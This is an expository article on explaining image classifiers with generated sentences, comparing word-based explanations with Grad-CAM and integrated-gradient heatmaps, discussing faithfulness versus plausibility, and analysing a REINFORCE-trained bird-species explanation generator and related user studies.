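# Explaining a classifier's decision in sentences: words as the units of explanation

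## Words as the units of an explanation

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image or a text, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which make too many small calculations for anyone to follow by reading them. Researchers in interpretability, or explainable AI, look for ways to tell people why a network assigned an input to a particular class. The explanation may be an image with the important parts marked, a list of features with weights, or a sentence in ordinary words. People give one another reasons in sentences, but someone can write a good sentence without knowing the reason. A fluent explanation of a classifier's decision may therefore sound right without describing what the classifier did.

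### A classifier and its internal features

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, used a classifier that sorts photographs of birds, from a collection of 11,788 images, into 200 North American species with an accuracy of 84%. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, write classifiers of this kind as g(f(x)), where x is the image and f computes the internal features, the numbers a network derives from the image on the way to its decision. The bird classifier, for example, has 8,192 features just before its final step. This step, g, turns them into 200 logits, one score for each species, and the classifier predicts the species with the highest logit.

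In the simplest version of g, each logit is a weighted sum of the features:

z_c = w_c · f(x) + b_c

where w_c is a list of 8,192 weights for species c and b_c is a constant. The influence of a feature on a class is the change in that class's logit when the feature changes, so in this simple case the influence of one unit of a feature is just its weight. Suppose a photograph gives a logit of 9.1 for "western grebe" and 7.4 for "Laysan albatross". When the network converts scores into probabilities, the gap of 1.7 makes the grebe about five and a half times as probable as the albatross. All of this is exact, and almost none of it helps a birdwatcher, who has no idea what feature 2,017 stands for.

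### Interpretation, explanation and the choice of units

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an interpretation as the mapping of an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that a person can make sense of. Arrays of pixels and sequences of words are such domains because people can look at them or read them, but abstract vector spaces and sequences that contain unknown words are not. The paper defines an explanation more narrowly, as the collection of features of the interpretable domain that contributed to the decision on one example. Inside a network, for instance, the class "western grebe" is a row of weights. Rendering that row as a typical picture or a set of words is an interpretation. An explanation would pick out the pixels or words that contributed to the network's decision on one photograph.

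*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) uses the terms differently. It collects a dozen rival definitions and proposes its own, in which an explanation describes facts about the model to help a person understand them, and an interpretation assigns meaning to that description. This usage has the advantage of separating the computed quantity from the meaning somebody reads into it. But Montavon and colleagues' definitions suit this subject better because they make the domain, and therefore the vocabulary, an explicit choice.

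That choice is wider than it may look. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, point out that pixels are rarely the units in which people understand images, and that an explanation need not consist of raw inputs at all. They start from a linear model, where each input has a coefficient and the contributions simply add up, and generalise it to

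f(x) = θ_1(x) h_1(x) + … + θ_k(x) h_k(x)

Each h_i(x) measures the degree to which an understandable unit is present in the input, and each θ_i(x) gives that unit's weight in this decision. The explanation is the list of pairs (h_i(x), θ_i(x)), and the number of pairs, k, should be small enough for a person to take in. The choice of h determines the unit of explanation, which is the smallest piece an explanation consists of.

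| Unit | What h_i(x) measures | Example for the grebe |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | the value of one point of the image | brightness at row 40, column 112 |
| Region | the pixels inside one patch, added together | the patch around the head |
| Concept | similarity to a typical example, or a learned feature | resemblance to a set of long-necked birds |
| Word | how well one dictionary entry matches the image | the match with "pointed" |

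Montavon and colleagues describe methods that divide the output score among the inputs. The scores for a pixel's three colour values add up to a score for the pixel, and the pixel scores add up to a score for a region. Addition cannot produce a word, because a word such as "pointed" is not a part of the image in the way that a patch is. The link between the word and the image, or between the word and the network's features, has to come from another source.

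### CLIP as the link between words and images

In much recent work, the link between images and words comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and texts in one vector space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector, the other turns a text into a vector of the same length, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how well they match. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine of the true pairings and lowered that of the more than one billion false ones. The trained networks can score any text against any image, so they can classify an image by picking the class name whose vector is nearest to the image's. CLIP equalled the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard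 image classifier, on the ImageNet collection without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50.

Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, used CLIP to put words in the place of h quite literally. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to separate benign from malignant breast masses, and another for skin lesions. They then approximated the classifier's weight vector w as a weighted sum of the vectors of 14 adjectives, such as "round", "coarse" and "asymmetric". If t(v_j) is the vector of word v_j and β_j its weight, then w ≈ Σ β_j t(v_j). Multiplying both sides by the image vector i(x) gives

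w · i(x) ≈ Σ β_j [t(v_j) · i(x)]

which is Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's form, with the match between word and image as h_j and a constant β_j as θ_j. For breast masses, "asymmetric" and "large" came out as the strongest words for malignant, and "round" and "symmetric" for benign, much as a clinician would expect.

The approximation is poor. The cosine between the real weights and the reconstructed ones was 0.11 for breast masses and 0.10 for skin lesions. In a least-squares fit, the square of that cosine is the share of the weight vector (by squared length) that the words capture, so the 14 adjectives captured about 1%. In a space of 512 dimensions, a common size for CLIP, 14 unrelated directions would capture nearly 3% of a random vector. The comparison is rough, since trained weights are not random and the cosine between weights does not measure agreement between decisions. Still, the adjectives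 seem a poor account of what the classifier computes. A longer dictionary would fit better, but the better fit would be weak evidence that the words explain the classifier, because 512 linearly independent words fit any weight vector perfectly, whatever they mean.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that machines and people have different concepts, so researchers should coin new words for the machine's. If they are right, any dictionary of existing words has gaps that no selection method can fill. But by Montavon and colleagues' criterion, a new word can't serve as an interpretation until the reader has learned it.

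### Selecting and ordering

A sentence adds order, which none of the rows in the table has. Let V be the dictionary, the fixed set of words, word pieces or short phrases that an explanation may use. To make a sentence of n distinct words, we need a selection S, which is a subset of V with n members, and an order π, which assigns the members of S to positions 1 to n. The sentence is the sequence π(1), π(2), …, π(n).

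There are 1,000! / (10! × 990!), or about 2.63 × 10²³, ways to choose 10 different words from a dictionary of 1,000. Each selection can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, which makes about 9.56 × 10²⁹ sequences. Real sentences repeat words like "a" and "with", but allowing repeats only raises the total to 10³⁰. The choice of words accounts for about 78 bits, and the order accounts for less than 22 because grammar rules out nearly all orders.

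The few bits of information carried by word order can change what a sentence describes. "A black bird with a red eye" and "a red bird with a black eye" contain the same words but describe different birds. Order also determines relations, such as whether the beak is longer than the head or the reverse, and what a negation applies to. "White neck and no red eye" is a different observation from "red neck and no white eye".

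The parallel with a weighted sum stops here, because the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allow other ways of combining the contributions, but require them to ignore order and keep each unit's effect separate. All 3,628,800 orders of ten selected units are therefore equivalent. The weights can support the claim that "red", "black" and "eye" each counted towards the decision, but they can't show whether the eye was the red thing. Separate weights also can't show that a combination counted. As Hendricks and colleagues note, "black" and "red eye" do little to identify the species on their own, while an all-black bird with a bright red eye is specifically a bronzed cowbird. Making "red eye" a single dictionary entry would capture some of this, but a hundred adjectives and a hundred nouns already give 10,000 such phrases, and the dictionary would still leave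 out the relations between phrases.

CLIP does not reliably supply the missing check. Its text network receives the words in order, but *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) reported that several image-text models scored at or below chance on tests of attributes, relations and word order. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) defines a bag of words as an unordered collection of concepts, without the structure that ties an attribute to its object. Delisle and Perona (2026) found that the weakness persists. In *CompoSET*, they built 1,776 pairs of nearly identical images whose captions differ in one detail, such as a colour or a position, and all 22 CLIP-like models they tested scored at or below chance.

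Researchers disagree about whether this flaw comes from CLIP's training or its design. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, offered a proof that no space of this type can represent basic image content and also get attribute binding, spatial relations or negation right. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, restated the conditions for content and binding and showed that some vectors do satisfy them, so any impossibility must come from an added assumption. Lo attributes much of the problem to training incentives, because web data very rarely contrast a caption with one that pairs the same words differently, and so ignoring pairing barely raises a model's training loss. On either view, a high CLIP score for a whole sentence is weak evidence that its words are in the right order.

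Most systems instead get their word order from a sentence generator, a model that produces a sentence one word at a time. At each step, it uses the image and the words so far to give every word in the dictionary a probability, then picks one. It stops when it picks an end marker. Producing ten words from a dictionary of 1,000 takes 10,000 probabilities, rather than a search through 10³⁰ sequences. The generator learns word order from the sentences it is trained on. After "a bird with a long pointed", the word "beak" is likely because people write that way, and it would be likely even if the classifier had not used the beak.

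### Faithfulness, plausibility and justification

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's decision, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. Their standard example is a generator trained on explanations written by people, which tends to produce plausible sentences, though nothing in its training guarantees that they are faithful. They also argue that human judges should have no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation.

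Words that are useful to people do not necessarily describe the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues gave 12 people without medical training the top words for benign and malignant skin lesions, and the participants' average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%. The words evidently carried some information about lesions, but they barely fit the classifier's weights.

Some systems give up faithfulness by design. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024), a language model turns a list of objects detected in the classifier's last layer into a sentence, with an instruction to leave out objects that do not fit the predicted class. This makes the sentence read better, but it can omit an object that the classifier relied on and that a reader would want to know about precisely because it does not fit.

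Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which explains how the model reached its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which explains why the visible evidence fits the output ("because it has red eyes", for a bird). They explicitly chose justification because they considered it more useful to people who know nothing about neural networks. But a justification can describe the bird accurately even when the classifier responded to the water behind it. The introspective sentence does describe the classifier, but "filter 2" is an undocumented feature and means nothing to the reader. A faithful explanation in words has to describe how the model reached its output in the kind of vocabulary that justifications use.

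A sentence may be demonstrably tied to a network's internal state and still not explain that state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) examine systems that turn an internal state into English and then rebuild the state from the English. They argue that successful rebuilding proves the text contains enough information to identify the state, but that such a text can still describe the state's role wrongly.

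A short sentence cannot be completely faithful. If each of the bird classifier's 8,192 features takes 32 bits, one internal state takes 262,144 bits, compared with about 100 for the ten-word sentence, so a great many states must share each sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that every interpretation is an approximation that loses information, so there will always be inputs on which it departs from the model's reasoning. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and inputs. For example, sentences about the bird classifier might be reliable for grebes and useless for sparrows.

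This seems right, with the reservation that an incomplete explanation can still be accurate. A sentence that mentions only the red eye omits nearly everything, but it is accurate if the red eye raised the logit. A scale of faithfulness should penalise a false claim more than a short one. Jacovi and Goldberg left the construction of such a scale to others, and it remains unfinished. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must rely on proxies with differing assumptions, so their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the stakes with a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful reason for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A high average faithfulness score across other defendants would be of little use to that judge, who needs to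 know how far to trust this particular explanation.

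## How a sentence differs from a heatmap or a list of features

For an image classifier, the usual alternative to a sentence is a heatmap, an image that marks how much each region contributed to a decision. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found heatmaps and similar overlays in 37 (72.5%) of the studies it covered. A heatmap has a direct mathematical connection to the classifier that a sentence lacks, but it can show only which regions contributed and how much.

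### Computing a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the classifier's last convolutional layer, where the internal features still have positions in the image. Each feature k forms a grid A_k with one value per cell. In VGG, a standard image classifier, the grid has 14 by 14 cells. The gradient ∂z_c/∂A_k(i, j) is the rate at which the logit of class c changes with the value in cell (i, j). Grad-CAM averages this rate over all Z = 196 cells to get one weight per feature:

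α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂z_c/∂A_k(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted features in each cell and replaces negative results with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

Suppose there are two features, with weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where they have the values 3 and 4 gets 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. A cell with the values 1 and 4 gets −0.3, so the map shows 0. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to 0 because cells with those values probably belong to other classes. Without this step, their maps sometimes marked more than the class in question. As a result, the map omits evidence against the class, and its values generally don't add up to the logit.

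Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, gives every pixel a score and does have a fixed total. Their starting point is a weakness of plain gradients. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although x is plainly the reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of any evidence (a black image, say), to the actual input x:

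IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i] dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly the change in the output. This holds for any number of inputs, provided F is differentiable almost everywhere, and the property is called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Suppose F is the logit for "western grebe", and its value is 9.1 for the photograph and 0.6 for a black image. Completeness requires the pixel scores to add up to the difference, 8.5. If the beak accounts for 3.1, the neck for 2.4 and the water for 3.0, then more than a third of the change comes from the water. Montavon and colleagues describe a study that summed the scores inside and outside the box around an object to measure how much a classifier relied on context. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations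 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x_1, x_2), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output, 1, to x_1, whereas the Shapley-Shubik method from economics assigns half to each variable. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them somewhat subjective. The attributions also depend on the baseline. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, x_i − x′_i, so a pixel that is as black as the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, the plumage of an all-black cowbird would get almost no credit, however much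 the classifier relied on it.

### Pixels are inputs and words are not

Both methods work because a pixel is an input to the classifier. Anyone with access to the network can differentiate a logit with respect to a pixel, or delete the pixel and rerun the classifier. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) uses deletion to compare heatmap methods. It divides each image into 196 patches and sets them to zero one by one, first starting with the most important patch and then starting with the least important. If the heatmap is good, the classifier's performance should collapse early in the first case and late in the second, so the score is the area under the second performance curve minus the area under the first. On ImageNet, the paper's own method scored 0.38 and an older one, attention rollout, scored 0.27.

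The same operations work on a list of weighted features, since each feature is either an input, such as a measured beak length, or a number inside the network. Somebody only has to name the features.

Unlike a pixel in a heatmap or a feature in a list, a word in a generated sentence is not part of the classifier's computation. In "this is a western grebe because it has a long pointed beak", the logit has no derivative with respect to "pointed", and deleting the word leaves the logit at 9.1. To test the claim, a researcher has to link "pointed" to something that can be changed, such as a region of the image or a direction in the classifier's feature space. The researcher can measure the effect of that region or direction correctly and still be wrong to link it to "pointed". In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) proposes a framework that traces each claim in an explanation to its evidence in the data, the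 model or the output, but concedes that this doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful.

Heatmaps don't entirely avoid the problem of words. A person who sees a bright patch over the beak and thinks "the pointed beak" has made the same link, with no evidence for "pointed". The difference is that the viewer, not the heatmap, supplies that word.

### How heatmaps fail

A heatmap can also look convincing while being unfaithful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the heatmaps. An explanation of a network should change when what the network has learned is destroyed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same picture throughout, and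 so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two kinds of map. The pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier reported that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, so success with users had not ruled out this failure.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the class. This looks sensible but can't be right, because the shuffled labels had nothing to do with the digits.

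The result for integrated gradients depended on how one compared the maps. After randomization, the outline of the bird was still visible, because the formula multiplies by the input. But randomization scrambled the signs, and the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Later work weakened the case for using the test to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put several objects in one image and trained networks to classify by only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, so its earlier failure was partly due to the choice of task. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that pure noise does very well on the test when similarity is measured with SSIM, a standard index for comparing images, because two unrelated noise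 maps have no covariance. They also found that guided backpropagation beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in tests that covered parts of the image with blurred patches. Part of the explanation is that randomizing the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization.

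Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats it as necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' work. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as a complementary check and reports that the maps of one method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers were randomized.

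Deletion tests also have problems. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the score may drop simply because an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that the results also depend on the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the score for the predicted class or the true class.

Randomizing the classifier's weights would be as informative a test for sentences as it is for heatmaps. A generator that receives only the photograph would fail, as guided backpropagation did, because it would describe the same pointed beak whether the classifier was trained or random. A generator that also receives the predicted class would probably pass, even without any access to the classifier's reasons, because a random classifier predicts other classes and the sentence would change with them.

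### Two classifiers and one beak

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap may leave out what a reader most wants to know. For example, two classifiers might share two feature grids, A_1 and A_2. A_1 is 1 wherever the image shows an orange beak, and A_2 is 1 wherever it shows a pointed beak. Each grid is 0 everywhere else. The first classifier's logit for some species is the sum of A_1 over all cells, and the second's is the sum of A_2. If a bird has an orange, pointed beak that covers six cells, both logits are 6.

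For the first classifier, Grad-CAM gives α_1 = 1 and α_2 = 0, so the heatmap is A_1. For the second, the weights are reversed and the heatmap is A_2. A_1 and A_2 are identical on this photograph, so the two heatmaps are too. But the correct sentence for the first classifier is "because the beak is orange", and for the second it is "because the beak is pointed". Painting the beak grey would reduce the first logit to 0 and leave the second at 6, while blunting it would leave the first at 6 and reduce the second to 0.

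Integrated gradients might partly separate the two classifiers, since one that uses shape would probably respond most along the beak's outline, but the reader would still have to guess the property from the pattern. Labelling the regions doesn't solve this. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for bird images, the interface names the nearest body part when a user hovers over the heatmap, so both classifiers would get the label "beak". The interface also lets users change an attribute of the bird and see the new prediction. This would separate the classifiers, but only because someone has already named the attribute.

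Conversely, the same sentence can be true of two classifiers with different heatmaps. Suppose a photograph shows two grebes side by side, and one classifier responds to the left bird's red eye while another responds to the right bird's. Their heatmaps have no bright cell in common, but "because the bird has a red eye" is true of both. A longer sentence could mention left and right, but it would still have limited ways to express amounts. "Because of the red eye and the long neck" fits a classifier that gets 90% of its logit from either feature.

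A sentence can hold far fewer bits than a heatmap. A 14 by 14 map with 8 bits per cell can hold 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 bits, while twelve words from a dictionary of 1,000 can hold at most 12 × log₂ 1,000, or just under 120 bits. The map therefore has about the capacity of thirteen such sentences, and even a 4 by 4 map would exceed one of them. Both figures are upper limits, because grammar excludes most sequences of words, neighbouring cells tend to have similar values, and people cannot distinguish 256 shades. More importantly, a format with more capacity cannot necessarily express everything a smaller one can. A single word, such as "orange" or "pointed", can specify which property of the beak is meant, which the map cannot do with all 1,568 bits.

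| | Heatmap | List of named features | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | to the nearest cell or pixel | only if a feature encodes it | roughly: "on the left" |
| Degree | a number for each place | a number for each feature | roughly: "mainly" |
| Total that must add up | with integrated gradients, but generally not Grad-CAM | in a weighted sum | none |
| Attribute | no | yes | yes: "orange" |
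| Relation | no | only if a feature encodes it | yes: "longer than the head" |
| Absence | the place at most | only against a baseline that has the feature | yes: "no red eye" |

The most serious drawback of a sentence is probably that it has no total to check. If pixel scores that should add up to 8.5 add up to 6, anyone can see that the calculation is wrong, but a sentence that leaves out the water still looks complete. Sentences are better at describing what is absent. In a weighted sum, a feature with the value 0 contributes 0, whatever its weight, so if a classifier rejects "bronzed cowbird" for lack of a red eye, the list has no entry for the eye. A heatmap with a suitable baseline could mark the eye, but it couldn't show that what was missing was redness.

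### Words that are already in the input

Text classifiers are a borderline case because the words in an explanation can also be input features. When a classifier labels a film review as positive, an explanation can highlight words in the review. One can delete these words or differentiate the output with respect to their vectors. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline for text in which zeros replace each word's vector. Summing the integrated gradients over a word's vector gives the word a score, and the scores of all the words again add up to the change in the output. This method doesn't need a generator or an image-text model to link the words to the classifier.

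But highlighted text is still a heatmap over words. It can only mark words that appear in the review, and its separate scores don't show whether the classifier combined "not" and "bad" as a negation. Readers may also assume that the classifier used a familiar word in its usual sense. A classifier may have learned that "brilliant" is common in sarcastic reviews, but a reader who sees it highlighted will assume that it counted as praise.

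Readers seem to benefit from highlighted words even when the highlights carry no information about the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with an AI system's help. Some saw words highlighted by LIME, a method that estimates the importance of each word, and others saw words highlighted at random. Both groups made reliably better decisions than people without explanations.

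### What people do with heatmaps and sentences

Another measure of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the classifier's decisions, and this is harder to achieve with an arbitrary picture. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which participants first studied examples with heatmaps, with no explanation, or with maps of visually conspicuous places that didn't depend on the classifier. The maps of conspicuous places left people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than no explanation did.

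In clinical use, even real heatmaps have added little. The medical imaging review cites a trial with 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI system's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. When participants changed a decision because of the explanation, 31% of the changes were for the worse. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, participants disagreed with the heatmaps 45.8% of the time. Those heatmaps may still be accurate, because if a classifier relies on the wrong part of an X-ray, its heatmap should highlight that part, and experts will dislike it.

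In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared the formats directly. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images. For each image, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. The suggestion came alone for 20 images, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a generated sentence for 20, and with both for 20. The same classifier produced all the suggestions, but the participants believed they were using four different systems.

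Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw only the sentence were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only the heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The sentence-only group agreed with the system 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other types of explanation. This tendency to agree helped them when the suggestion was right but its explanation was poor. Some of the study's effects lost significance after a correction for multiple comparisons, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

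The generator's design may be one reason for the over-reliance. It learned from radiologists' reports and received the predicted finding along with the image features, so it would write a radiologist's case for pneumonia whenever the classifier predicted pneumonia. Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, not how faithful it was to the classifier's decision. Even correct information could do harm, since people were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with a comparatively accurate sentence than when it came with no explanation.

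Participants still ranked the system with sentences first on average and the one with heatmaps last, behind the system that gave no explanation. They also estimated the heatmap system to be 17% less accurate than the sentence system. But people may not always prefer text. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a later study with separate text and visual conditions, found that textual explanations did not consistently raise people's estimates of a system's accuracy.

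In Kayser and colleagues' study, the sentence and heatmap together worked best when a good explanation came with a right answer or a poor explanation with a wrong one. In those cases, people who saw both were 6.3 points more accurate than people with no explanation, 4.5 points more accurate than with the heatmap alone and 7.1 points more accurate than with the sentence alone. The benefit remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A sentence that mentions fluid at the base of the left lung is easier to doubt when the heatmap next to it highlights the right shoulder.

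## Sentence generators trained on human descriptions

The kind of generator that Kayser and colleagues used for chest X-rays dates back to 2016, when Hendricks and colleagues generated sentences to explain bird classifications. They said a good explanation should mention attributes that distinguish the predicted species and should mention only what the photograph shows. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" fails the first condition because it fits both a Laysan albatross and a western grebe. A general definition of the species can fail the second because one photograph may not show every mark it lists.

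### The training sentences

Reed, Akata and colleagues collected the sentences for *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions* (2016), hiring workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a photograph and described the bird's appearance in at least ten words. Workers were told not to name the species or describe the background or the bird's actions. A labelled diagram provided words such as "tarsus" for people who had never studied birds. Hendricks and colleagues count five sentences for each of the 11,788 photographs, or about 59,000 in all, but Reed and colleagues report collecting ten for each.

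Nobody told the workers which species they were looking at, so they could not have been explaining why a bird belonged to it. Hendricks and colleagues stress this themselves. Training on descriptions makes the method easy to apply. XAITK's *Natural Language Explanations for Fine-grained Image Classification*, a page in a collection of explanation software, notes that any set of images with descriptions will do, even if the descriptions are not explanations.

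### One word at a time

The generator consists of two stacked LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a memory from one step to the next. The first takes the previous word or, at the start, a marker that opens the sentence. The second combines the first one's output with the bird classifier's 8,192 internal features for the image and a vector for the predicted species, and outputs probabilities for the next word. The system then draws the word at random according to these probabilities.

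Hendricks and colleagues first trained an LSTM to write sentences from images, then made a vector for each species by averaging the LSTM's internal state over that species' training sentences. The vector the generator receives for "western grebe" therefore summarizes how people describe western grebes and does not come from the classifier.

Training adjusts the generator to predict each next word of the human sentences. The loss is

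L_R = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_t log p(w_{t+1} | w_0, …, w_t, I, C)

where N is the number of training examples in a batch, w_0 to w_t are the human's words so far, I is the image and C is the species. If the generator gives the human's next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss for its sentence. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.61. The formula in the 2016 paper lacks the minus sign, but training minimises L_R, so without the sign it would make the human's words less likely.

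### Rewarding sentences that identify the species

When the loss scores one word at a time, a generator can do well with bland sentences, because people write bland sentences. "This is a white bird with grey wings" is a valid description of several species. The loss does not measure whether the sentence as a whole singles out one species.

Hendricks and colleagues therefore trained another network, a sentence classifier, to guess the species from a human description without the photograph. It was right for 22% of descriptions it had not seen, where guessing among 200 species would be right for 0.5%. They then fixed its weights and used it to score the generator's output. The reward for a sampled sentence w̃ is the probability that the sentence classifier gives to the correct species:

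R(w̃) = p(C | w̃)

Training minimises L_R − λ E[R(w̃)], where E is the average over the sentences the generator might produce and λ sets how much the reward matters.

Training a network ordinarily involves calculating how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Sampling words interferes with this calculation. Suppose the generator has produced "a black bird with a", and the next word will be "red" with probability 0.6 or "white" with probability 0.4, followed by "eye". Raising 0.6 to 0.601 almost never changes the sampled word, so the sentence and its reward stay the same and the derivative is zero. On the rare draws where "white" changes to "red", the reward jumps and has no derivative.

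REINFORCE, a technique from reinforcement learning, gets round this by differentiating the average reward, which changes smoothly with the probabilities. The average is the sum of p(w̃)R(w̃) over all possible sentences. For any given sentence, R(w̃) is a fixed number, so only p(w̃) depends on the generator's weights W. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient is

∇_W E[R(w̃)] = E[R(w̃) ∇_W log p(w̃)]

The right-hand side is again an average over sentences that the generator produces, so a few samples can estimate it. In the example, suppose the reward is 0.5 for "red" and 0.1 for "white". If p is the probability of "red", the average reward is 0.5p + 0.1(1 − p), which rises by 0.4 per unit of p. REINFORCE gets the same figure by sampling. With p = 0.6, a draw of "red" contributes 0.5 × 1/0.6, or about 0.83, and a draw of "white" contributes 0.1 × (−1/0.4) = −0.25. The average, weighted by each word's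 probability, is 0.6 × 0.83 − 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.4. A single draw can move the generator in the wrong direction, but over many draws it moves towards sentences that reveal the species.

### What the results measured

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full model with four others that lacked the image, the species, the reward or some combination of these. CIDEr measures how many word sequences a generated sentence shares with the human sentences for the same photograph, giving rare sequences more weight. To find the class rank, they compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species and recorded the correct species' rank. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five models' sentences from best (1) to worst (5) on 91 photographs.

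| Model | Image features | Species | Reward | CIDEr (higher is better) | Class rank (lower is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | yes | no | no | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Definition | no | yes | no | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Species added | yes | yes | no | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Reward added | yes | no | yes | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Full model | yes | yes | yes | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

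Adding the reward raised CIDEr more than adding the species did, and adding both raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The full model was also best on the other measures. The bird watchers preferred it only slightly, however. Its average rank was 2.78, while random ranking would give an expected average of 3, with a standard error of about 0.15 over 91 rankings. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, or about 2 if both bird watchers independently ranked all 91 photographs. The description model came second in this ranking according to the paper's text, but fourth according to its table.

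The definition model came second, although it doesn't use the image. The only thing it gets from the classifier is the name of the species, so it writes the same sentence for every photograph of that species. It still beat the description model on all three measures, including the one that compares each sentence with what people wrote about that photograph. If a model can score this well without access to the classifier's features, a good score is no evidence that a sentence reports how the classifier used them.

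The sentence classifier identified the species from 59.13% of the full model's sentences, compared with 22.32% for the description model and 22% for human descriptions. Hendricks and colleagues considered this comparison unfair because the reward had trained some of the models to satisfy this classifier. Expert opinion has a different bias. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) found that people tended to favour explanations that resembled the answers they had already given. A bird watcher who identifies bronzed cowbirds by the red eye may similarly prefer a sentence that mentions it, regardless of what the classifier used.

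### The missing weights

The generator receives the features f(x) and the name of the winning species, but not the weights w_c, which determine how much each feature counts towards the logit.

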